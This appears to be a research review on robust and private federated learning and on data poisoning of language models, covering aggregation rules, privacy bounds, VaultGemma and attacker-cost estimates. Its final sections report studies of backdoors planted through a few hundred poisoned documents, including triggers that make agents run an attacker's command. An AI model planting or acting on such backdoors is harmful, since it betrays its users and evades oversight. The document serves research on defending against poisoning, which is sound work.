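| Examples per worker | Privacy alone | Both together | Robustness alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.0001 | 0.000000001 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.00001 | 0.01 |
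| 1 | 10,000 | 0.1 | 0.01 |

Privacy adds little error compared with robustness when each worker has 10,000 examples, but with 100 examples the privacy term alone is as large as the error of answering zero. The combined term for privacy and robustness is smaller than the privacy term by a factor of d/f in every row. Allouah and colleagues note in their slides that it is smaller whenever there are more parameters than bad workers. The "trilemma" therefore adds very little to the error of a large model, provided the server uses a suitable rule. With the coordinate-wise median, the proven upper bound has an extra factor of d in the combined term, which makes that term ten times the privacy term in this example.

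The proof of the middle term reduces the problem to one worker with real data. It sets the data of f other workers to −1 and the data of the rest to +1. A robust method has to be accurate for every group of n − f workers that might be the honest group, so its output reveals the remaining worker's average to within roughly n/f times the method's error. Differential privacy limits how accurately anyone can learn that average, so it also limits the method's accuracy.

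For 100 workers with 10,000 examples each, the full lower bound assumes an ε_DP below about 0.006, a far stricter privacy level than any in common use. Allouah and colleagues say that another proof technique would remove this condition but give a somewhat weaker bound.

The algorithm matches the lower bound up to a logarithmic factor when the loss is smooth and strongly convex (bowl-shaped). Each worker clips the gradient of every example to a maximum length, averages the clipped gradients and adds Gaussian noise. It then updates its momentum with the noisy average and sends the momentum to the server. The server combines the workers' momentums with SMEA, which is too slow to run with many workers because it checks every group of workers that could be the honest ones.

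If the workers trust the server, privacy and robustness can help each other. A robust method already limits how far a few people's data can move the result, so it can hide any one person's data with less noise.

### Shared secrets in place of a trusted server

In a follow-up presented at the ICML conference, *Towards Trustworthy Federated Learning with Untrusted Participants*, Allouah, Guerraoui and Stephan (2025) look for a middle way. They assume that each pair of workers shares a secret random seed, which the two can exchange once over an encrypted connection before training. Both workers generate the same noise from the seed, then one adds it to its gradient and the other subtracts it.

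Workers A, B and C again have the honest gradients 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2. A and B share the number 5, A and C share −3, and B and C share 7. In each pair, the first worker adds the shared number to its gradient and the second subtracts it. A sends 0.8 + 5 − 3 = 2.8, B sends 1.0 − 5 + 7 = 3.0, and C sends 1.2 + 3 − 7 = −2.8. The server can't work out any worker's gradient from these values, but their average is exactly 1.0, the same as the average of the gradients. Each worker also adds a little noise, because the exact average could reveal something about one person.

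A Byzantine worker need not subtract its share, and the shared noise makes honest messages look very different from one another. The server therefore needs a rule that works despite noise in many dimensions. The paper's rule is a form of iterative filtering that needs no threshold for suspicious variance. Each pass lowers the weights of outlying messages and brings at least one weight down to zero. The server keeps the weighted average with the smallest maximum variance across all passes. The guaranteed κ is only 1.5 times SMEA's, and a fast version takes time proportional to fnd log d. This is practical for small systems, but with a billion users, a million of them Byzantine, and a trillion parameters, it would take more than 10²⁸ operations per round.

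This time the privacy guarantee covers a worker's entire dataset. Apart from logarithms, the cost of privacy for bowl-shaped losses and large d is of the following order:

- d/(n² ε_DP²) with a trusted server.
- (f + 1)d/(n² ε_DP²) with shared secrets, even if all the bad workers reveal theirs to the server.
- d/(n ε_DP²) if each worker relies on its own noise.

With 1,000 workers, ten of them bad, shared secrets add about 11 times as much error as a trusted server would, while independent noise adds 1,000 times as much. This advantage shrinks as the share of bad workers grows. If a tenth of the workers are bad, shared secrets add about a tenth as much error as independent noise, however many workers join.

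Other assumptions also weaken the trade-off. In their conference slides, *Trustworthy Federated Learning with Untrusted Participants*, Allouah, Guerraoui and Stephan (2025) list two. The first is that a trusted intermediary shuffles the messages so the server can't tell who sent which, and the second is that attackers lack the computing power to break encryption. Either one allows accuracy close to what is possible with a trusted server. The second requires cryptography throughout training, which is slow when combined with operations such as medians.

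The experiments are small, and their privacy guarantees are weak. In the main comparison, 100 workers trained a network with 431,080 parameters on images of digits or clothing for 30 rounds, and the honest workers all had similar data. With five bad workers, the method reached 83 per cent accuracy on digits and 72 per cent on clothing, the same as private training with a trusted server and no attackers. Workers that relied on their own noise struggled to exceed 30 per cent. But ε_DP was between 26 and 40, and even at 26.4 the guarantee allows one worker's data to multiply the probability of an output by up to about 290 billion.

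### Language models trained privately from scratch

Google has trained a language model with a much smaller ε_DP, under easier conditions. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) describes a billion-parameter model trained with differential privacy throughout its main training run. Google held all the data and computed all the gradients, so the server was trusted and the *Trilemma* bound doesn't apply.

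The guarantee is ε_DP ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰, but it protects sequences of 1,024 tokens, not users. A long document may fill several sequences. The training mixture could also include the same document up to seven times, and the guarantee applies to each repeated sequence separately. For a short document that appears seven times, the simplest calculation gives an ε_DP of 14. Someone who wrote hundreds of web pages has no meaningful guarantee for all of them together.

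The table compares VaultGemma with Gemma 3 1B, which Google trained without differential privacy, and with GPT-2, an older model with 1.5 billion parameters.

| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-E (easy science questions) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a text continues) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues estimate the gap at roughly five years of progress. Privacy may not account for all of it, because VaultGemma used Gemma 2's data and older training recipe. The large drop in general knowledge is expected, though, because a fact that appears in only a few sequences is hard to distinguish from the private details the noise is meant to hide.

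In return, the model showed no detectable memorisation. The developers gave it 50 tokens from each of about a million samples of training text and checked whether it produced the next 50, exactly or nearly. Every earlier Gemma model reproduced training text this way at a measurable rate.

Private training also required very large batches, with about 518,000 sequences in each of the 100,000 rounds. According to Google Research's *VaultGemma* announcement, the noise makes training less stable and greatly increases the computation needed. Based on the reported settings, the length of the noise vector in a round's average was about 4 per cent of the cap on the length of one sequence's gradient, even though the model had some 2,000 times as many parameters as the batch had sequences. A round can evidently be useful even when d is far larger than the number of vectors it averages.

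VaultGemma is still a poor test of the 2022 claim about models with trillions of parameters. Its 13 trillion training tokens form about 13 billion sequences, or 13 per parameter, so d was smaller than n for the dataset as a whole. A model with a trillion parameters trained on data from a billion users would have 1,000 parameters per user, and the noise would have to hide everything a user had written. El-Mhamdi and colleagues are right that privacy reduces accuracy, and the loss is large even at a billion parameters. But VaultGemma's existence is evidence against reading their theorem as ruling out useful private language models.

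No larger successor to VaultGemma seems to have appeared by mid-2026. In a June talk, *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice*, Sinha (2026) still presented VaultGemma as the example of private training at production scale, and turned to fine-tuning on companies' own data. *Protecting Private Code in IDE Autocomplete using Differential Privacy* (2026) also fine-tunes an existing model, in this case for completing code. Fine-tuning takes much less computation, but it protects only the data added at that stage. El-Mhamdi and colleagues made this objection in 2022, and the VaultGemma developers repeat it, warning that such models can give a false sense of security.

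Differential privacy also gives some protection against poisoning, because its bound on the influence of training data holds even when the data is malicious. Ignoring the additive term δ, one poisoned sequence could multiply the probability of any behaviour in VaultGemma by at most 7.4. For ten sequences, the simplest calculation raises that limit to a factor of 485 million, which is too weak to protect against an attacker who can publish a few web pages.

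## Attackers who can change only their own data

Most people who supply data to a large model can at most poison that data, because someone else's machine computes the gradients. The lower bounds for Byzantine workers might therefore not apply to these attackers.

### Turning a gradient attack into a dataset

Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022) argue in *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks* that limiting attackers to changing their own data does not help the defender. They study personalised learning, in which each user i has a model θᵢ and all users share a global model ρ. Training minimises every user's loss on their own data, plus a penalty λ(ρ − θᵢ)² that pulls θᵢ and ρ together. In each round, the server sends out ρ, and each user refits θᵢ and returns only the gradient of the penalty, 2λ(ρ − θᵢ).

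Suppose three honest users have so much data that their models stay at 9, 10 and 11, and a fourth user wants ρ to settle at 20. At 20, the honest gradients sum to 60λ, so a Byzantine user would cancel them by sending −60λ. A user who follows the procedure sends the same gradient if their own model is 50, since 2λ(20 − 50) = −60λ. The attacker therefore only needs a dataset whose best-fitting model is 50. In linear regression, they can label each ordinary input with 50 times its value. With λ = 1 and 1,000 such examples with inputs of size 1, the penalty pulls the attacker's model only from 50 to 49.94, and more examples bring it closer to 50.

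The theorem covers convex losses and a constant step size. If a gradient attack steers the global model to a target, and the attacker's gradients converge to a fixed value, then some poisoned dataset brings the global model as close to that target as the attacker likes.

The proof assumes that enough data from one user determines that user's model, whatever the other users supply. Farhadkhani and colleagues prove this for linear and logistic regression when the inputs vary in every direction. The assumption generally fails for deep networks, because swapping two neurons changes a network's parameters but not its outputs, so no amount of data can determine a single set of parameters. The theory still covers training the last layer of a network whose other layers are fixed, provided the attacker can find inputs that produce the internal representations the attack needs.

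The equivalence also applies only to the final model. In a particular round, a Byzantine worker can send gradients that a poisoner can't produce. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of the function max(x, y), whose slope with respect to x is 0 or 1 for any data. A Byzantine worker can still report a slope of 1,000.

The attack can require little data. In linear regression a single example is enough, but its input has to grow in proportion to the number of users and its answer in proportion to the square of that number, so a simple check for outliers would catch it. With examples of ordinary size, the number needed grows with the square of the number of users. In a test on MNIST with ten honest users holding 6,000 images each, 2,000 crafted images were enough to make the model label every digit as the next one up. These were random images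 moved close to the boundaries between classes, with some pixel values outside the valid range. A version restricted to valid pixel values also worked but needed far more images.

A different penalty stopped the underlying gradient attack on MNIST. If the penalty is the distance between ρ and θᵢ instead of its square, no user can pull on ρ with a force greater than λ. In the example with four users, ρ then settles between 10 and 11, however extreme the attacker's data. So the equivalence makes poisoning as harmful as a gradient attack on the same system, which may do little harm if the system limits each user's influence. *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning* (Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues, 2026) adds that the proof considers only the classic method of summing the users' gradients and does not extend to servers that use a robust aggregation rule.

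### Lower bounds that already hold for poisoned data

A simpler argument leads to much the same conclusion for robust rules. The impossibility proofs compare pairs of scenarios. Any group that is bad in one scenario is honest in the other, so the messages it sends are ones that real data would produce.

This pattern underlies a corollary in the paper on the equivalence. If f of the n users are bad, any guarantee under poisoning must allow an error of at least f/(n − f) times the greatest distance between two honest users' models. With ten bad users in 100, that is one-ninth of the distance.

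Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relevance of Byzantine Robust Optimization Against Data Poisoning*, compare the training error that data poisoners and Byzantine workers can cause. They assume that the variance of the honest gradients is at most G². The honest loss can be non-convex, but it must have no suboptimal minimum where training could get stuck. They prove that poisoners alone can force an excess loss of order (f/n)G²/μ, as in the lower bound for Byzantine workers, and that a trimmed mean with momentum keeps the excess loss to the same order against Byzantine workers. Defending against Byzantine workers rather than only poisoners therefore increases the worst-case excess loss by at most a constant factor.

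That factor might still matter. For 100 workers, ten of them bad, with G = μ = 1, the lower bound of Allouah and colleagues is 0.016, while the rule with a κ of 0.29 guarantees an error of at most about 0.14. A poisoner could therefore be up to nine times less harmful than a Byzantine worker without contradicting any of these theorems.

The 2024 paper also considers bad data scattered among honest workers. If b of the m examples on every worker are corrupt, they add an error of order (b/m)σ²/μ, where σ² is the variance of the gradients within one worker's data. Suppose workers differ a lot from one another but each has fairly uniform data, with G² = 5 and σ² = 1. The error is of order 0.5/μ if a tenth of the workers are entirely corrupt, and of order 0.1/μ if the same amount of bad data is spread evenly across all workers. But a developer who pools everyone's data is like a single worker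 whose σ² includes the differences between contributors. In this example σ² becomes 6 and the error is of order 0.6/μ, so pooling the data doesn't remove the effect of disagreement between contributors.

### Errors on unseen data

A model can fit its training data well and still do badly on new data. The 2024 comparison of poisoners and Byzantine workers avoids this problem by assuming that each worker draws a fresh example in every round. Boudou and colleagues study the more common case, in which each worker has a fixed dataset, and find that the two kinds of attacker are no longer equivalent.

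Uniform stability measures how much a trained model can depend on any one example. The instability is the largest change in expected loss on any test example that can result from replacing one example in one honest worker's dataset and retraining. For instance, if a model is the average of 1,000 numbers between −1 and 1, replacing one number moves it by at most 0.002. The expected difference between a model's error on its training data and its error on new data from the same sources can't exceed the instability. Adding a bound on instability to a bound on training error therefore gives a bound on the expected error on new data.

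For convex losses with no bad workers, the instability is at most 2ηC²T/(nm), where η is the step size, C is the greatest length of any example's gradient, T is the number of rounds and m is the number of examples per worker. Bad workers change the factor 1/(nm) to 1/((n − f)m) and add a term to the bound. The table gives that term for 100 workers, up to constant factors.

| Bad workers | Poisoned data: f/(n − f) | Byzantine, at least: √(f/(n − 2f)) |
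|---|---|---|
| 34 | 0.52 | 1.03 |
| 40 | 0.67 | 1.41 |
| 49 | 0.96 | 4.95 |

With 40 bad workers and 1,000 examples per worker, the ordinary term 1/((n − f)m) is only 0.000017, so nearly all of the instability comes from the bad workers.

The Byzantine figures come from an attack on SMEA, the rule that averages the n − f gradients with the least variance. Suppose a model has one parameter, and every example's gradient is a number between −1 and 1. Thirty honest workers send 1 and thirty send −1, so their average is 0. The 40 Byzantine workers all send 2.06. SMEA selects the 40 Byzantine gradients and 20 of the honest 1s, because their variance is only 0.25, compared with 1 for the 60 honest gradients, and returns their average, 1.71.

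If one honest example with gradient 1 is replaced by one with gradient 0, the Byzantine workers see that an honest gradient has dropped slightly and switch to numbers so large that SMEA discards them. The result is then almost exactly 0. Changing one example has therefore reduced the parameter's movement in every round from 1.71 step sizes to almost nothing.

Poisoners' gradients come from real examples, so they can't send 2.06, and they have to choose their data before training starts, so they can't react. Some instability remains because a small change in the gradients can abruptly change which ones SMEA averages. With three workers and f = 1, it averages the two closest gradients. If the honest gradients are 0 and −1 and the poisoned one is 0.99, SMEA returns 0.495. If the worker whose gradient is 0 has ten examples, and the gradient of one example changes from 0 to −1, that worker's gradient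 becomes −0.1. The two honest gradients are then the closest pair, and SMEA returns −0.55.

The lower bound for Byzantine workers applies only to SMEA with at least a third of the workers bad. Another rule might be more stable. For smaller shares, Boudou and colleagues give only an upper bound, of order √(f/(n − f)). With one bad worker in 1,000, this expression is 0.032, compared with 0.001 for a poisoner, but they leave open whether such a gap really exists.

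Instability is also a worst-case measure. To show that it can produce real errors, Boudou and colleagues construct a data distribution on which the error gap equals the instability divided by 4(n − f), which is 240 when 40 of 100 workers are bad. The damage on this distribution is therefore much smaller than the instability alone would suggest. Byzantine workers still do more damage than poisoners, by the same ratio as their instabilities.

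The experiment uses this artificial distribution and 15 workers with one example each, of whom between one and seven are bad. Under poisoning, the measured gap closely matched the theoretical bound. The Byzantine attack produced a larger gap than poisoning did for every number of bad workers, even when fewer than a third were bad. This confirms that the construction behaves as the proof predicts, but it can't show how large the difference would be on real data.

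If the difference does matter in practice, a server could reduce it by making workers prove that their updates come from a dataset they committed to in advance. Boudou and colleagues suggest cryptographic proofs that don't reveal the data. Such proofs would limit a Byzantine worker to poisoning its own data.

### When only the labels are wrong

Some attackers can change only the labels on their data. For example, somebody who marks spam as legitimate chooses the label but did not write the email. *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2024) shows that against such attackers a plain average can be a better defence than a rule designed to resist attacks.

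A wrong label has a limited effect on the gradient. In softmax regression, a simple classifier, changing an example's label shifts its gradient by √2 times the length of the input. If no input is longer than 10, the shift is at most about 14. If one worker in ten has wrong labels, the average gradient moves by at most about 1.4.

Let δ be the share of poisoned workers. Let A be the greatest distance between a poisoned worker's gradient and the honest average, and ξ the greatest such distance for an honest worker. Peng and colleagues prove that training with a plain average reaches parameters where the squared honest gradient is of order δ²A². For robust rules the error depends on ξ instead, because these rules treat unusual honest workers as attackers. The table gives the orders for A = ξ = 1, again without constants. Centred clipping shortens each vector's difference from a reference point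 before averaging.

| Poisoned workers | Plain average | Trimmed mean | Centred clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.01 | 0.016 | 0.1 |
| 30% | 0.09 | 0.56 | 0.3 |
| 40% | 0.16 | 4 | 0.4 |

No method that treats all workers alike can do better than order δ² times the smaller of A² and ξ². When A is no larger than ξ, the plain average is therefore optimal up to a constant factor. The average's guarantee holds even when more than half of the workers are poisoned. This is consistent with the breakdown point of one half, which assumes that attackers can make the error arbitrarily large.

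The plain average loses its advantage when honest workers are alike. If ξ falls to 0.1 while A stays at 1, the trimmed mean's error at 10 per cent drops to about 0.00016, while the error of the plain average stays at 0.01.

Peng and colleagues trained models on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with ten workers, one of which had flipped labels. When the data were divided at random, the plain average was clearly worse than the robust rules in softmax regression, though it did well with neural networks. When each worker held a single class, the plain average was the best rule in every test, but every rule did worse than training without an attack. Part of that gap was unavoidable because the poisoned worker held the only examples of one class, so no honest worker could supply the correct labels.

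*Topology-Independent Robustness of the Weighted Mean under Label Poisoning Attacks* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) extends the result to networks without a server, where each worker takes a weighted average of its neighbours' models and its own. In these networks, the error of a robust rule depends on the worst-placed honest worker. For example, if one worker in ten is poisoned, an honest worker with only two neighbours combines three models, including its own, and one of those three may be poisoned. The weighted average's error depends on the overall share of poisoned workers, one in ten, and not on the shape of the network.

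The weighted average can even outperform robust rules when the honest workers form separate groups, linked only through poisoned ones. Gaucher and colleagues showed that Byzantine workers in such positions make any guarantee impossible. But a worker with poisoned labels still averages and passes on models as the procedure requires, so information travels between the groups. A robust rule may discard that information. In a test with ten workers holding one digit each, the weighted average did about equally well on two networks, while five robust rules did much worse on one of them.

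All of these results assume that the attacker follows the training procedure. This assumption is reasonable when a company computes the gradients from its users' labels. It is riskier when training runs on the attacker's own machine, because an attacker who alters the software as well as the labels can set a plain average of the gradients to any value.

### How many attackers to expect

Shejwalkar and colleagues object that researchers in this field often assume unrealistically large attacks, in which 20 to 50 per cent of workers are bad. Phones that run Google's keyboard app, Gboard, help train its word predictions. The app has about a billion installations, so an attacker would need 250 million phones to control 25 per cent of them. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider at most 0.1 per cent realistic for attackers who poison data, and at most 0.01 per cent for those who break into phones and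 alter the updates.

Their argument is largely about cost. They estimate that each phone would cost an attacker about $25, so even 0.01 per cent of Gboard's installations, or 100,000 phones, would cost $2.5 million. The attacker would also have to evade malware detection and keep up with frequent changes to the app. Anyone with that much access could make more money from bank fraud or ransomware. An insider who could reach a tenth of the phones could probably also control the server, and no aggregation rule protects against that.

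The table shows accuracy in their tests when the server takes a plain average.

| Dataset | No attack | 0.1% poison their data | 0.01% alter their updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST (handwritten characters) | 83.4 | 81.4 | 73.4 |
| CIFAR-10 (small images) | 86.6 | 85.1 | 82.9 |
| Purchase (shopping records) | 85.4 | 85.3 | 76.4 |

Shejwalkar and colleagues call the plain average highly robust on this evidence. That is fair for poisoned data, but losing ten percentage points of accuracy when one phone in 10,000 is bad is not a small loss. Very few bad phones take part in any round, but a plain average puts no limit on the size of their updates. Simple defences largely solve this. Existing robust rules kept the loss below one point in most settings, even when 1 per cent of phones were bad, and capping the length of each update worked as well as more elaborate rules. Limiting how many examples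 each phone could contribute was enough against poisoned data.

These tests measure only attacks meant to lower overall accuracy. An attacker who wants to change the answers on one subject may succeed without noticeably affecting overall accuracy.

The low percentages are also judgements, drawn from surveys and discussions with experts, and they assume that the operator already keeps out fake accounts. Shejwalkar and colleagues reply that if an attacker can run millions of fake accounts, the company should fix its security before it trains on users' devices at all. Farhadkhani and colleagues (2022) regard fake accounts as normal on social media, citing Facebook's removals. Those removals are weak evidence of how many fake accounts remain, since they count only the ones Facebook caught. But Farhadkhani and colleagues also point out that genuine users have reasons to mislead a recommendation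 system, such as promoting a product or a political view, and checking identities doesn't prevent that.

The two sides largely describe different systems. A phone costs money, and its maker can check its software for tampering. An account on a platform or a page on the open web costs almost nothing, so a limit based on the price of phones doesn't apply to a model trained on posts or scraped text.

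## How many poisoned documents it takes to alter a language model

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a certain trigger, so it may not affect overall accuracy. Researchers used to measure how hard it was to plant one by the share of the training data an attacker had to control, such as 0.1 per cent. In a dataset of 260 billion tokens, that is 260 million tokens, more than most attackers could insert. If attacks needed a fixed share, the size of the datasets would protect large models.

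In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues tested this assumption by holding the number of poisoned documents fixed while increasing the amount of clean data.

### The same effect from 250 documents

The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They trained each size on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice as much text. The datasets contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions. They trained three models for each combination, 72 in total.

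The poisoned documents taught a model to write gibberish after a trigger and to write normally otherwise. Souly and colleagues chose this behaviour because they could measure it without further training. They had each model continue 300 test prompts, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the continuations. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is. A value of 50 means that each token is as hard to guess as one of 50 equally likely options. They counted the attack as a success if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, since the text was noticeably degraded by that point. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size, but the attack failed with 100.

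The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.007 per cent of the smallest dataset (6 billion tokens) and 0.00016 per cent of the largest (260 billion). This 43-fold difference had little effect on the outcome. The backdoor also began to work after a similar number of poisoned documents in every run, although by then the larger models had been trained on far more clean text.

In a second experiment, Souly and colleagues tested a different behaviour, switching from English to German, on Pythia, an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters. They resumed its training from the halfway point and varied the poisoned share from 0.1 to 5 per cent. Success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen, but the attack needed more examples when many of them fell in the same batch. The researchers suggest that a model must take a certain number of separate training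 steps on poisoned data to learn the behaviour, but they have not tested this explanation.

Models far larger than 13 billion parameters are already in use. Llama 3 405B trained on about 60 times as much text as the largest model in these experiments, so 250 poisoned documents would make up 0.0000027 per cent of its data. Nothing in the experiments suggests that a model of that size would require more poisoned documents, but any claim about such models is an extrapolation.

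### Clean data that strengthens a backdoor

Fine-tuning gave a similar result. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. Raising the total number of examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed how many poisoned ones the attack needed. They also used OpenAI's public fine-tuning service to teach GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch languages. That attack's success rate passed 80 per cent at between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples in total.

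The number of poisoned examples needed is not quite constant. Formulas the researchers fitted to these two experiments imply that 100 times as much data raises it by three to five, though the researchers warn that other formulas could fit the same range. The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, mattered more. Cutting it to one-sixteenth of its value raised the number of examples needed for an 80 per cent success rate from 20 to 90.

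For every poisoned example, the Llama datasets also included one harmful request without the trigger, followed by a refusal. These refusals may even have helped the attacker, because the model could learn from them that the trigger determined whether to comply. The clean data that grew a hundredfold were harmless instructions that did not contradict the backdoor, which complicates the idea that they diluted the poison.

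*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) shows that poisoned data with no effect on its own can alter a model when mixed with other data. The researchers instructed a copy of Qwen3-8B, an open model, to answer in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German, and a fresh copy of the model trained on them alone never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 lists that the original model had written for other users, the model trained on the mixture answered in German on 72 per cent of prompts that mentioned Michael, and never on the control prompts. Training for just as long on the 5,000 poisoned lists alone had no such effect.

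They explain this with a simple regression model. In the poisoned data, the task and the trigger always occur together, so either could account for the German. Suppose the task is a feature of size 3 and the trigger a feature of size 1, with weights a and b, and fitting the poisoned examples requires 3a + b = 1. Training that favours small weights gives a = 0.3 and b = 0.1, so the task accounts for nine-tenths of the output. On a new prompt with the trigger but a different task, the output is only 0.1. Fitting clean examples of the same task also requires 3a = 0, so b must be 1 and the trigger alone produces the full effect.

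The number of poisoned examples still matters. In another of their experiments, with the model Gemma-3-4b-it, 600 poisoned examples in a large clean set produced the target behaviour in 77.3 per cent of responses to the trigger, but 100 in a set of the same size produced it in only 7.7 per cent. Neither the number nor the fraction of poisoned examples determines success by itself. Screening data in batches can therefore miss a batch that does no harm on its own but may plant a backdoor once the developer adds it to the rest.

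### What a bound on average loss leaves out

The resilience theorems limit the average loss on honest workers' data. If no honest document contains the trigger, the model's response to the trigger does not affect that average. A training method could therefore meet the strictest version of the guarantee, with ε = 0, and still produce a model with a backdoor.

For a fixed number of poisoned documents, the lower bounds also shrink as datasets grow, while the backdoor in the experiments works equally well. If every token counts as an equal contribution, and G = μ = 1 and B = 0, then under the bound of Allouah and colleagues the excess loss that no method can rule out for 250 documents is about 0.000009 in the smallest run and 0.0000002 in the largest, a 43-fold drop. The two results are compatible because the bound concerns an average over all honest data, while the backdoor concerns a few inputs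 that honest data never contain.

The theorems also don't explain why 250 documents succeed where 100 fail. In Allouah and colleagues' worst case, bad workers need only match the number of honest workers with evidence on the disputed point. No honest worker has evidence about a trigger the attacker has invented, so by that reasoning a single document would be enough. The threshold that Souly and colleagues found must have another cause, probably the number of examples a network needs to learn an association at all. A worst-case theorem about combining gradients can't give that number, because it depends on how these networks train.

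A guarantee against backdoors would have to apply to individual outputs and hold for up to a given number of poisoned documents. Some methods that train models separately and combine their outputs by voting can provide this kind of guarantee.

These experiments strengthen one part of the case that El-Mhamdi and colleagues made in 2022. They show that unvetted contributors can change a language model while supplying a tiny share of its data, and that adding more data doesn't reliably stop them. But the experiments don't test the 2022 theorem. Its bound depends on how much honest contributors disagree, which the experiments don't measure, and the models had no defence against poisoning during training. The results therefore can't show that every defence would fail, or that an effective one would greatly reduce accuracy.

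### How ordinary performance declines

Poison can also make a model worse at ordinary text, and here the fraction does matter. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, trained pairs of language models that were alike except that one of each pair had poison in its data. The models had between 135 million and 1.3 billion parameters. The poison was gibberish in one set of runs and text that switched language in the other, at higher rates than backdoor studies use. They then compared perplexity on clean text. The relative increase, Δ, roughly followed a power law,

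Δ ≈ Cεᵃ,

where ε is the poisoned share of the tokens (not the resilience error), C is a constant and the exponent a was not a whole number.

That is surprising because the theory for smooth models predicts an exponent of 2. Suppose clean data have the loss θ² and poisoned data the loss (θ − 1)². Training on a mixture with a fraction ε of poison minimises (1 − ε)θ² + ε(θ − 1)², which gives θ = ε and a clean loss of ε². One per cent of poison therefore raises the clean loss by 0.0001, and two per cent raises it by four times as much. The general proof likewise shows that a little poison moves the best parameters by an amount proportional to ε, and that the clean loss rises only as the square of this move because it is flat at its minimum. Halder and colleagues prove this for any loss that is analytic (smooth enough to equal its own power series) and curves upwards in every direction at the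 clean minimum. Stopping training early can add a term proportional to ε, but no fractional powers.

Heavy-tailed data, in which rare and extreme examples carry a substantial part of the signal, can break the rule. Suppose the learner caps every value at τ. A higher cap keeps more of the rare clean signal but gives each poisoned example more influence. If the cap loses 1/τ of the signal and the poison shifts the result by ετ, the best cap is τ = 1/√ε. Both errors then equal √ε, and the damage, which depends on their square, is proportional to ε. Cutting the poison rate by a factor of 100 therefore cuts the damage by a factor of 100, compared with 10,000 under the smooth model. If the lost signal instead falls as 1/τ², the damage is proportional to ε^(4/3).

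Halder and colleagues prove this law for caps that adapt to the poison rate. They also solve a regression model exactly and find that its exponent depends on the amount of data per parameter. For one choice of tail, the exponent is 1 when data are plentiful and 0.5 when each parameter has only a handful of clean examples. Plentiful clean data dilute the poison everywhere, but when data are scarce, a single poisoned example can dominate the parameter it reaches, so lowering the poison rate reduces the number of damaged parameters without reducing the damage to each. Simulations of the regression model matched both exponents.

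The link to language models is a hypothesis that Halder and colleagues leave to future work to establish. They propose that limited training time acts as the cap, because it leaves the model undertrained in directions where the loss curves only slightly. In support, they measured the curvature of one 168-million-parameter model and found the heavy tail their account requires. They must also assume that the length of training is close to the point where the two errors balance.

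A fractional exponent can also arise more simply, from a mixture of whole powers. For example, if the damage at poison rate ε is ε + 10ε², it rises from 0.011 at one per cent poison to 0.2 at ten per cent. A straight line through those two points on a log-log plot has a slope of about 1.26. Experiments over a wider range of poison rates would help to distinguish such a mixture from a true fractional power.

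Larger models also had a higher exponent and a higher constant when they had trained for the planned number of tokens. A higher exponent means that the damage falls faster as the poison rate falls, so larger models can be less fragile when the rate is low. With invented figures, if the damage is Δ = ε for a small model and Δ = 2ε^1.2 for a large one, the large model is damaged more only when the poison rate is above about 3 per cent.

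At the poisoning rates that matter for backdoors, the model's ordinary quality would probably fall too little to notice. If Δ equalled ε, 250 poisoned documents in Souly and colleagues' largest run would raise clean perplexity by 0.00016 per cent.

### More harmful behaviour

Gibberish is easy to teach but not very useful to an attacker. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to make models that operate a computer do something more dangerous, which was to run a command of the attacker's choosing whenever they met a trigger. They poisoned only the pretraining data, which totalled 100 billion tokens for each model. They then put the models through full, clean post-training, the further training that turns a raw language model into an assistant or agent.

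The table gives the percentage of test prompts on which the finished agent ran the command at least once in 32 attempts, when 0.1 per cent of the pretraining data was poisoned.

| Parameters | Trigger that occurs in ordinary requests | Rare trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1 | 2.1 |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9 | 4.0 |
| 4 billion | 92.7 | 10.5 |

All three sizes were trained on the same amount of text, so the rise comes from the models rather than the data. This result is closer to the 2022 claim that size is a danger than the main experiment of Souly and colleagues, where data mostly grew along with the models. But it covers only three small models, and the link has been measured but not proved. Standard tests did not reveal the poison. After pretraining, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5 per cent on a set of benchmarks, and the unpoisoned ones averaged 58.3 per cent.

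A few hundred documents would not have been enough in Hu and colleagues' experiment. At 0.1 per cent, the poison came to about 500,000 short documents. When they cut it to 2,500, the rare trigger worked on only 1.4 per cent of prompts, in a single training run. Those 2,500 documents held about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 250 longer ones that had reliably produced gibberish. The comparison is loose, because the behaviour was harder and the model went through clean training afterwards. Still, the figure of 250 clearly applies only to particular behaviours. Hu and colleagues did not vary the amount of clean text, so their results do not show whether the number of documents needed for a harder behaviour also stays nearly constant as clean text increases.

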